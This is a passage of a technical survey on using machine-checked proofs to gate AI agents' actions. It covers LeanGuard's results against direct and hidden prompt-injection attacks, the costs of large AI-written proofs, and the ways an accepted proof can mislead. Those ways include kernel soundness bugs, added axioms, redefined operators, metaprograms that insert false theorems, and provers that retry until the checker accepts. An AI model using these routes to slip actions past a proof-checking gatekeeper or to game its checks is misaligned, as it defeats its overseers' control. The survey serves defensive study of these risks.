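| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The agent | Checks the agent's proof | Every outcome in the tool's model respects the contract |
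| Executable proof-constrained actions | An SMT solver | Solves a formula | The action is consistent with the rules and the current state |
| CaMeL and Progent | The people who wrote the rules | Applies the rules | The action follows the rules |
| Shields | An analysis of a world model | Usually looks up the action | Everything that can follow in the model can be kept safe |

### How much work still gets done

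*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. LeanGuard's rules are Lean programs. One requires an agent to look up an order before changing it, and another requires the customer to have confirmed the exact change. An AI drafted the rules from written policies, and people corrected them. Sankar and colleagues proved once that the program applying the rules always gives the answer their mathematical definition requires, so LeanGuard needs no new proof for each call.

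*Type-Checked Compliance*, by Rashie and Rashi (2026), also applies Lean to financial agents. It translates two sets of US rules into Lean, one on brokers' access to markets and one on how they supervise their staff, and checks each proposed action against them.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five small Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In the first test, the agents handled 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. These tasks required 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they made none, as expected, because it carries out only the calls that its rules allow.

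The agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% when it refused forbidden calls without explanation. When it also explained which rule a call had broken, they completed 70.9%. The gap between that and the unguarded agents' 72.7% could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from the shop, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations.

The second test used seven other settings, including travel, finance and medicine, and added attacks. Some attacks gave the agents harmful instructions directly, and others hid them in text that the agents would read. LeanGuard let the agents read records but approved almost no changes.

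| Measure in the second test | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Hidden attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed, telephone company only | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded, telephone company only | 55.1% | 2.4% |

The telephone company's tasks rarely required changes, so LeanGuard blocked attacks there without blocking useful work. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed none of the harmless tasks, because they couldn't make a booking, a trade or a case note. Half of the harmless tasks that agents completed only when LeanGuard was off were medical, and in those LeanGuard had blocked the patient's registration. The low rate of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a gatekeeper that allows ordinary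 work would stop attacks.

Some attacks worked without any forbidden call. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the agent changed no records through its tools. The harm was in what it told the user, such as a false bill or a manipulated diagnosis. A proof about each tool call wouldn't have stopped these attacks either, unless the contract treated messages to the user as actions and banned false ones.

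Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent on the customer-service tasks. A call that broke LeanGuard's rules took effect in 2.6% of runs with Progent and 2.0% with no guard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it counts violations of LeanGuard's rules, and Progent enforces different ones.

Another experiment did produce proofs for individual calls. LeanGuard had refused 252 calls in the customer-service tasks because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong card. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for a small correction to each call and prove that the rules would allow the corrected version. It succeeded for 88, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. The median time was 2 milliseconds and the longest 70. These proofs were easy because the rules were simple and Lean had only a short list of corrections to try.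 The search ran after the tasks had ended, so nobody knows how much it would have helped the agents.

### Certificates that an action was authorised

Several companies and researchers use "proof" to mean a record that somebody approved an action. For example, if a manager approves a payment of 500 euros to an account at 10:02, and the system signs and stores the approval, the record can prove who approved what and when. It would be just as valid if the account belonged to a fraudster. The kind of proof the Airlock checks is about the payment's effects, for example that the total stays within 2,000 euros for any provider behavior the model allows.

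*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) belongs to the first kind despite its name. Its certificates contain approvals, the agent's assumptions, and enough information to reconstruct the decision. They also state whether the approval could have stopped the action or whether the system only learned about the action afterwards, which a simple "approved" label would not show. Wang tested the method on 96 recorded action sequences from four types of agent software.

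*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that issues a certificate when the records show that every step had permission, that nothing happened after a refusal and that nobody has altered the history. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds to a very simple task and 4.4% to the running time of a batch of tasks. The certificate depends on the records being complete. If an agent found a way to act without leaving a record, the system could still issue a certificate.

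*From Intent to Execution Grant*, by Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a permit that covers one exact action and works only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permit arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. This prevents an approved payment from going out twice. The paper states that a permit doesn't show that the evidence behind it was true, that the system carried out the action correctly or that the result was good.

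Checking such records often takes much less computation than running the agent. An auditor can use the records that *PACE* (2026) describes to recheck each decision without rerunning the agent. But this check only confirms that the gatekeeper applied its rules correctly.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes proof-carrying output, a method that combines a record with a real proof. For example, an AI might calculate somebody's tax and prove that the amount follows from signed documents under the tax authority's published rules. Before anyone uses the answer, the user runs an independent checker and stores a cryptographic commitment to the question, the answer and the proof in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The user reveals the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues have built examples for tax, self-driving cars and recommendations. The proof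 shows that the calculation follows the rules, but a false income statement would still lead to the wrong tax.

### What one payment costs

Suppose an agent has committed 900 euros of its 2,000-euro budget and wants to pay 500 more. With the ledger described above, the obligation is

900 + 500 ≤ 2000.

The table compares ways of checking a payment like this with the payment itself. The first three times were measured on different machines and tasks, and the last two rows are illustrative figures.

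| Step | Time or cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Apply fixed rules | 0.0011 milliseconds | Average that Wu and colleagues measured for the fixed rules in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* |
| Let an SMT solver decide | 0.44 milliseconds | Average from the same tests, for the solver alone |
| Find and check a short Lean proof | 2 milliseconds | Median that Sankar and colleagues measured for corrected calls |
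| Make the payment | 500 milliseconds | Illustrative |
| Undo a wrong payment | 40 euros of staff time, with the money lost in one case out of five | Illustrative |

On these figures, finding and checking the proof takes 1/250 as long as the payment. But most of the payment's 500 milliseconds is spent waiting for the provider, which requires almost no computing. Adding the two numbers and comparing the total with the budget takes less computing than any other check, so a proof of such a simple fact can't save the gatekeeper any work.

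Checking saves money by preventing wrong payments. On the illustrative figures, a wrong payment of 500 euros costs 40 + 500/5 = 140 euros on average. If one payment in 1,000 would break the contract, checking saves an average of 14 cents per payment, and the two milliseconds of computing cost far less than a cent. If using the language model to write each proof costs another cent, the saving falls to 13 cents, and a contract that cost 650 euros to write would pay for itself after 5,000 payments.

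This assumes that the gatekeeper never blocks a good payment. If it blocked one in 100 because the agent couldn't find a proof, and each case took 20 euros of someone's time to resolve, the blocked payments would cost an average of 20 cents per payment requested. The gatekeeper would then cost more than it saved, however quickly it checked the proofs.

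## What does it now cost to find and to check a large proof?

Each payment proof in the last section was about a single sum, so a computer could find and check it in milliseconds. A proof about a whole program or a deep theorem can run to millions of lines. AI now finds such proofs far faster than people can, but many of them are much longer than the ones people used to write, and a checker has to process each one in full.

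### Proofs that people wrote by hand

For years, the standard examples of verified software were seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof took 20 person-years, and CompCert, a C compiler whose proof took about six. CompCert's proof shows that its machine code behaves as the C program specifies, so any safety property of the C program also holds for the machine code.

About 165,000 of seL4's 200,000 lines of proof show that the code does only what its specification allows. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large software proofs which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, a statement ten times as long needs a proof about 100 times as long, while ten separate statements of the original length need only ten times as much proof. This is a strong reason to split a system into parts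 and verify each separately.

Newer projects have more lines of proof per line of code. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies an engine that compiles other programs while they run. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel.

| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
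| CompCert | About 10,000 | About 100,000 | 10 |
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| SafeJIT | 6,476 | 485,000 | 75 |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 |

SafeJIT's total includes two proofs, one for each of two processor types. These proofs and the one for xv6 are about the compiled machine code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, but the proofs have to cover registers and memory addresses that don't appear in the C program. SafeJIT also fits the idea that proofs grow faster than the statements they prove. Its first version had 4,400 lines of C and 45 lines of proof for each line of C. After its developers made the engine faster, it had about 1.5 times as much code and 2.5 times as much proof.

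The xv6 proof revealed 11 bugs, some of which could crash the kernel. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, but it doesn't show that every process keeps making progress or that one process can't read another's data.

### From 239 tests to 180 million lines

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a much bigger project, in which Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

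The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Suppose a library reads image files. Its fuzz test is a small program that takes any string of bytes, hands it to the library as if it were an image, and exits. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a specification:

For every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

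According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, failed assertions (checks in the code for conditions that should always hold) and memory errors, such as writing outside the permitted area. The libraries' developers had already written the tests, which saved much of the work of specifying what to prove. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, so no fuzzer could try a meaningful share of them.

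Claude proved the property for 239 of these small programs. It wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. The world model describes a RISC-V processor, the behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Each program is single-threaded and contains all the library code it needs.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Keles (2026) says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project, a total that may include work left out of the final proofs. The Russian site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. That is about 33 lines per instruction, compared with about 180 for xv6, where the agents had to prove much more than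 the absence of crashes.

The work took a few weeks. At seL4's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years, though people would surely have written shorter proofs.

As with the payment program, getting stuck on a proof could reveal a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that years of fuzzing had missed. One error, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, was a security flaw that let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

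The specification is weak in one respect. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would pass, because it would never crash. Claude proved more about two other pieces of software. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of the language's behavior. The researchers then ran 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so were known exceptions. Such a comparison is useful even after a proof, because it can reveal mistakes in the formal description.

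The proofs also assume a setting that few people use. Most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, in programs that load shared libraries at startup, which the model doesn't allow for. The model also leaves out multithreaded programs and faulty hardware. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the fixed version and offers no assurance to anyone still running the old one.

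*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to do the same for ordinary x86 programs on Linux. These programs usually rely on glibc, a standard library that selects heavily optimised routines to suit the processor. The version of glibc's text-comparison routine that Leip's team had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and four jumps on RISC-V. Leip's team has proved a security property for full runs of one x86 program, but the proof assumes a specific processor and allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up.

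### The price of finding a proof

Finding a proof about a short program now costs about a dollar. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), three agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 1,325 proofs about a benchmark of 1,007 small Rust programs in 35 hours, for $1,792 in total. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and the slowest took 70. The agents also found the proofs in the hardest group, which cost about three times as much as those in the easiest.

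Larger projects have also become much faster. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert and its proof from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original took six person-years, but the agents had it to work from, so the two times are not directly comparable. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page paper by OpenAI on the equations of fluid flow, assuming 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as long for a research page. OpenAI formalised it in 17 hours. The assumptions are crude, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, AI was hundreds of times faster.

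The best-documented case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents turned the known proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in August 2026. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote none of the proof. Researchers at Imperial College London have funding until 2029 to produce a more general and readable version, and in the current phase they plan to assume some of the deep results that the agents proved.

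The agents' first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together well. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others. An agent could pick any open statement and prove it by assuming that the statements it depended on were true. The finished map has 29,511 theorems.

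Before trying to prove a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma by argument, and another then found a counterexample by working through a case. The review kept the agents from working for hours to prove something false. It wasn't needed for soundness, because Lean would never have accepted a proof of that lemma. The agents also often misjudged how hard a step would be. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

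### How long a checker needs

Compiling the Fermat proof from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory, or about 563 core-hours. The Riemann hypothesis proof is longer, at 17 million lines, but an independent checker accepted it in under 28 minutes.

Part of this gap probably exists because the figures measure different things. Compiling a Lean proof from source includes some searching, as checking the surgical arm's proof did, because a line may call for simplifying an equation without giving the steps. An independent checker normally receives the proof with those steps already filled in.

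The Fermat proof's rate gives a rough idea of what other large proofs might need. The table applies that rate to the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, at an illustrative price of 5 cents per core-hour.

| Proof | Lines | Core-hours | Time on 96 cores | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program with 18,000 instructions (estimate) | 600,000 | 26 | 16 minutes | $1.30 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (time measured) | 13 million | 563 | 5 hours 52 minutes | $28 |
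| All 239 programs (estimate) | 180 million | 7,800 | 3.4 days | $390 |

Rocq and Lean work differently, so the estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, the computing needed to check these proofs would cost very little compared with the labour that went into seL4.

Checking still takes far longer than running the program once, which might take a millisecond on a small file. In 26 core-hours, a fuzzer trying 1,000 inputs a second per core would test about 94 million files, but there are 4.3 billion possible files of exactly four bytes. The proof covers all of those and every other file up to 64 MB. But as with the packet filters, the proof isn't worth checking for a single run, since one could open the file in an isolated environment instead.

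If each software release by an AI agent is an action that needs a proof, a gatekeeper with 96 cores would delay it by about 16 minutes. Most releases could wait that long, but that delay would be unworkable for a trading program that rewrote itself every second.

### The first proof is rarely the shortest

Five days after the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, a version about 220 times shorter appeared, with 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both proofs by computer.

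The first proof that an AI finds can therefore be much longer than necessary. If the AI is searching for any valid proof, the proof doesn't have to be short. It may prove the same fact many times, follow a roundabout route, or work through cases one by one when a single argument would cover them all.

Each agent working on the Fermat proof handled its own statement and shared little with the others. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. About a fifth of all the lines are exact copies, and generated text that keeps each file's settings fixed makes up another 31% of the proof by size. Deleting the copied lines would not be enough for a reduction like the one for the Riemann hypothesis, which must come mostly from better arguments or much more compact ways of writing them.

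Shortening a proof takes extra work once but speeds up every later check. It is therefore worthwhile when many people will check the same proof, but much less so when a gatekeeper will check an agent's proof once and discard it. Checking time may also shrink less than the number of lines, because a short line can set off a long calculation and a complete check must include any library results the proof uses. A proportional reduction would cut the 28 minutes to under 8 seconds.

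About 11,700 of the Fermat files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may use. Some set the limit at 2,000 times the default, and some remove it entirely. A gatekeeper that accepted such settings from an untrusted AI could get stuck on a single proof, so it would need to set its own time limit and reject any proof that exceeded it.

### Why more computers may not help

If theorem B relies on theorem A, a checker that works in order has to finish A before it starts on B. In a proof with a long chain of such dependencies, most of the cores would be idle much of the time.

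Prove2Me avoided this by checking each theorem separately and assuming the statements its proof relied on. This let thousands of checks run at once, but it isn't sound by itself. If the proof of A assumed B and the proof of B assumed A, both would pass although nobody had proved either. So when the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the agents told readers to wait for an independent recheck, which would also confirm that the theorems didn't depend on one another in a circle. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them into a single project the day after. Two outside tools then accepted the result, including a separate version of Lean's kernel written in another programming language.

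Some single steps are also slow. SafeJIT's proof is about a copy of the compiled program, so Lean has to confirm that the copy matches the real file byte for byte. The kernel does this in one calculation, which takes about 80 seconds. More cores wouldn't speed it up unless someone first split it into parts.

Memory can limit how many checks run at once. The machine that compiled the Fermat proof had about 5 GiB of memory per core. If each check needs that much, a laptop with 16 GiB could run only three at a time and would take about eight days.

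Many Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines, so a checker can save time by not rechecking the library for every proof. *AXLE* (2026) describes a service that loads the library once and then checks only the new proof against a separate file with the statement to be proved. This is much faster than the stricter tools, but it assumes that everything already loaded went through the kernel in the normal way. Lean lets users write programs that alter Lean's own working state, and such a program could insert a false theorem without the kernel checking it. *AXLE* reports that this is rarely a problem with ordinary AI-written proofs. However, Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is meant to work against a hostile AI, which would have strong reason to try this, so a gatekeeper facing such an AI would need one of the slower tools.

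### When the code changes

Popular software changes every week, and a proof about the old version may not hold for the new one. SafeJIT allows for this by compiling each part of the engine that generates code as a separate function with its own proof. When one function changes, Lean mostly has to recheck only that function's proof.

Proofs about machine code are especially easy to break by changing the program or its compiler. Adding one instruction can shift the address of everything after it, and a new compiler version can produce different instructions from the same C code. A proof that contains exact addresses would then fail even though the program still works.

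Proofs can also break when the software they depend on is updated, even if the claim stays the same. When the Fermat project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files had to change, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. The newer software handled some of the steps differently. In such cases, maintaining a proof includes redoing part of the work of finding it.

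If each repair cost as much as an average proof in the VeriContest experiment, repairing 5,672 files would cost around $7,700. This is a guess, since the files are far more specialised than contest programs, but it suggests that for software that changes often, people will spend more on repairing proofs than on checking them. The seL4 and CompCert teams could hardly have afforded to rewrite a fifth of their proofs for every upgrade. A project that uses AI for the repairs might be able to, provided the specification stays the same and nobody has to read the new proofs.

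### Getting people to use verified software

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging protocol Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, proving among other things that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read past messages. The proofs apply to the existing, unmodified machine code, so Signal doesn't have to switch to a new program to benefit.

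The proofs depend on 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. At an illustrative 200 lines an hour, one expert would need 130 hours to read them. A computer can check the other 6.5 million lines without anyone reading them, so human reading time is likely to run out before computing power does. Leip points out that some of the reading is needed only once, because the same description of a processor can be used for every program that runs on that processor.

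Limited human attention is also why Mathlib is unlikely to accept the Fermat proof as it stands. Mathlib has over 2,600 contributions waiting for review, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. The agents' proof has no comments, its names are machine-generated, and its versions of famous theorems cover only the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. The kernel accepted every line, but other mathematicians would struggle to build on the proof.

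For ordinary software, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* expects AI to reduce the cost of writing specifications and proofs, but sees two obstacles that may last longer. The first is program size. The paper treats projects of more than a million lines as a high-risk bet and recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, a limit still more than 20 times the size of seL4. The second is that organisations change slowly and may not adopt verified code even when it exists, so the paper advises funders to agree on a concrete adoption plan before paying for the proofs.

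## What does an accepted proof still leave to trust?

When a proof checker accepts a proof, it confirms that a formal statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. A payment with an accepted proof could still break the family's budget if the checker has a bug or the agent slipped in an axiom of its own. It could also break the budget if the definitions or the statement don't mean what the family thinks, or if the program that makes the payment differs from the one in the proof. People have found or demonstrated failures of all these kinds, most of them in 2026.

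### A false proof that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from an AI. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick in the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

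In Lean, every expression has a type, such as "whole number", and a proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. The kernel therefore checks proofs by checking types. The bug was in how the kernel handled types that contain themselves inside a container, such as a tree that keeps its branches in a list of trees. The kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type for these. If the container's type had an extra label that its contents never used, the kernel dropped that label from the auxiliary type without checking it. Kumar's proof hid an expression with the wrong type in such a label.

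Nanoda did check the label, but the hidden expression also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developer had fixed only a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

De Moura names no genuine published proof that relied on the kernel bug. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it, because the software that reads the code checks the labels too. An attacker needed a *metaprogram*, a program that runs while Lean processes a file and can pass definitions directly to the kernel. Even so, in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) advised organisations that use Lean for security to recheck existing proofs with the repaired kernel.

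De Moura rejected suggestions to restrict metaprograms because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. A gatekeeper that receives proofs from an untrusted AI needs a kernel that does the same.

### How much a second checker helps

If each of two checkers has a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a false proof, and their bugs are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. This applies only to accidental errors, because an attacker who knows a bug in each checker can build a proof that exploits both, as Kumar's proof did. The checkers must also be independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

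Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that kernels like Lean's contain too much. He also wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that passed a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right about proofs in ordinary use.

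A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. Claude, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, wrote such a checker, con-leche, and its soundness proof. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a mathematical model built from sets, if set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, so one has to trust that kernel at least once. The compiler and the supporting software that runs con-leche could also have bugs. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

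De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four others, including both of these. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, so a soundness proof doesn't have to make a checker slower. Running five equally fast checkers still takes five times the computing of one. De Moura warns that the current method of passing proofs to outside checkers won't work for the billion-line libraries some people now propose.

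The software around a kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short, nonsensical "proof" that Lean displayed as checked. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, and the kernel was sound.

### Axioms and hidden assumptions

Most Lean proofs rest on three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third lets them choose a member of any nonempty collection.

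Anyone can add axioms to a Lean proof. An agent could declare as an axiom that its spending never exceeds 2,000 euros, then prove this limit in one line. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof, since the conclusion follows from the axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses, including the one behind `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. A gatekeeper can therefore reject any proof that uses an axiom outside a fixed list.

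The list of axioms doesn't show assumptions stated in the theorem itself. Suppose an agent proves that it stays within budget if every supplier gives a 50% discount. This theorem might need only the standard axioms, but it is useless if no supplier gives the discount. Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, recommend asking whether a theorem's conditions can ever be satisfied. If they can't, the theorem is true but applies to nothing.

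### A plus sign that multiplies

Definitions are harder to police, because a proof needs them and most are harmless. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example, which in standard Lean notation is:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication for whole numbers. The theorem then states that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, and `rfl` proves it by calculation. Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. The file compiled, passed a separate run of the kernel and used no suspicious axioms. These checks were correct, because the proof is valid for the statement as the file defines it.

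In a payment proof, a similar line could make the plus sign return the smaller of two numbers, so that the obligation 900 + 5000 ≤ 2000 would be true. The Airlock, the gatekeeper in the holiday example, prevents this by writing the obligation itself. Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator for the same purpose. It checks that the untrusted proof establishes exactly the statement in a file that the recipient trusts.

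This doesn't help if the trusted file has a bad definition. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested six tricks in tiny Lean files. Listing the axioms exposed two, and rerunning the kernel exposed one. The other three relied on misleading definitions or types and passed every automated check, including nanoda. Only someone who read the statement and its definitions would notice them.

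### Four questions about AI-written proofs

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned these concerns into a test for Lean code written by AI. The test, described in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), checks whether the formal statement matches the claim in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel.

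Buzzard's example of a mismatch looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but nobody can prove it, so this kind of mistake does little harm. Mistakes are dangerous when they make a statement easier to prove than the intended one.

Checking what a theorem states can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's theorem classifying the finite simple groups takes only a few lines to state, but those lines depend on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense for honest mistakes, since accidentally leaving a group off the list would have made the theorem false and the proof would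 have failed. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because if the list allowed any group at all, the theorem would be trivially true.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of them came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

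*The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports what happened when the site's AI agents asked Buzzard's questions about 26 of its own Lean files.

| Question | How to answer it | Result for the 26 files |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match the claim in words? | Read the statement and its definitions | The site corrected 13 claims that went further than the proofs |
| Does the code compile? | Compile it in an isolated environment | 24 compiled in the newest version of Lean |
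| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Check for placeholders and extra axioms | No extra axioms, but eight theorems used a standard one that the site said they avoided |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Run other checkers | After repairs, every checker accepted every file |

A change to Lean's library caused the axiom discrepancy; the eight theorems were unchanged. The isolated environment matters because Lean code can contain programs that run when it is compiled, and these could in theory delete the user's files.

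### When an AI translates the mathematics

People increasingly use AI to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, a task called autoformalisation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a successful translation can leave the original argument unchecked.

A chatbot was asked to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is at least zero for every such x. The chatbot produced a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean confirmed the theorem, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

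Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. A lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a certain solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean lemma requires m + 5. The Lean version is weaker, so it doesn't establish the lemma in the paper. A bound involving the fluid's pressure also differs, and the Lean version is proved by a different argument. The paper's versions may still be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

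A Lean proof can be valid even if it mistranslates the paper's argument, because the kernel checks it independently of the paper. As Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge, the Lean code still shows that the theorem is correct, provided somebody has translated its statement faithfully. A gatekeeper needs only a valid proof of the right obligation, so a mistranslated argument is harmless, but a mistranslated obligation could let a harmful action through.

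In another of their examples, a statement changes meaning when it is translated into Lean. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But the standard Lean function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 without warning, and Lean will still accept proofs about it. In a safety rule, "the lowest risk among the approved plans is under 1%" could be true because there were no approved plans.

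Their theorem concerns whether such definitions make sense in general. Suppose a text defines n in the same way for a more complicated equation with at least nine unknowns. To translate the text faithfully, an AI must know whether any suitable n exists. No algorithm can decide this for every equation, even with a device that solves the halting problem. The device could determine whether the equation has a solution for one particular n, but we might have to check infinitely many values. Bastounis and colleagues show that other ambiguities can be harder still, with no upper limit on their difficulty, and conclude that no AI can resolve them all.

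As with Rice's theorem, a translator that sometimes declines is still possible. It could require a proof that n exists before using it, and would then reject some meaningful definitions but accept no meaningless ones of this kind. The theorem also does not show how often ordinary texts contain such problems.

Measured error rates matter more in practice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an agent whose Lean translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. Bastounis and colleagues describe a Meta project that claimed to have formalised much of 26 mathematics textbooks, mainly with other AIs checking the translations. Meta reported translating 56% of one book's target statements, but a reader who examined them found none that were accurate.

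### A prover that keeps trying until the checker accepts

When people make a mistake in a formal statement, the proof often fails, which alerts them to the mistake. A system that tries many versions of the statement and keeps whichever one the checker accepts will tend to find mistakes that make the proof succeed.

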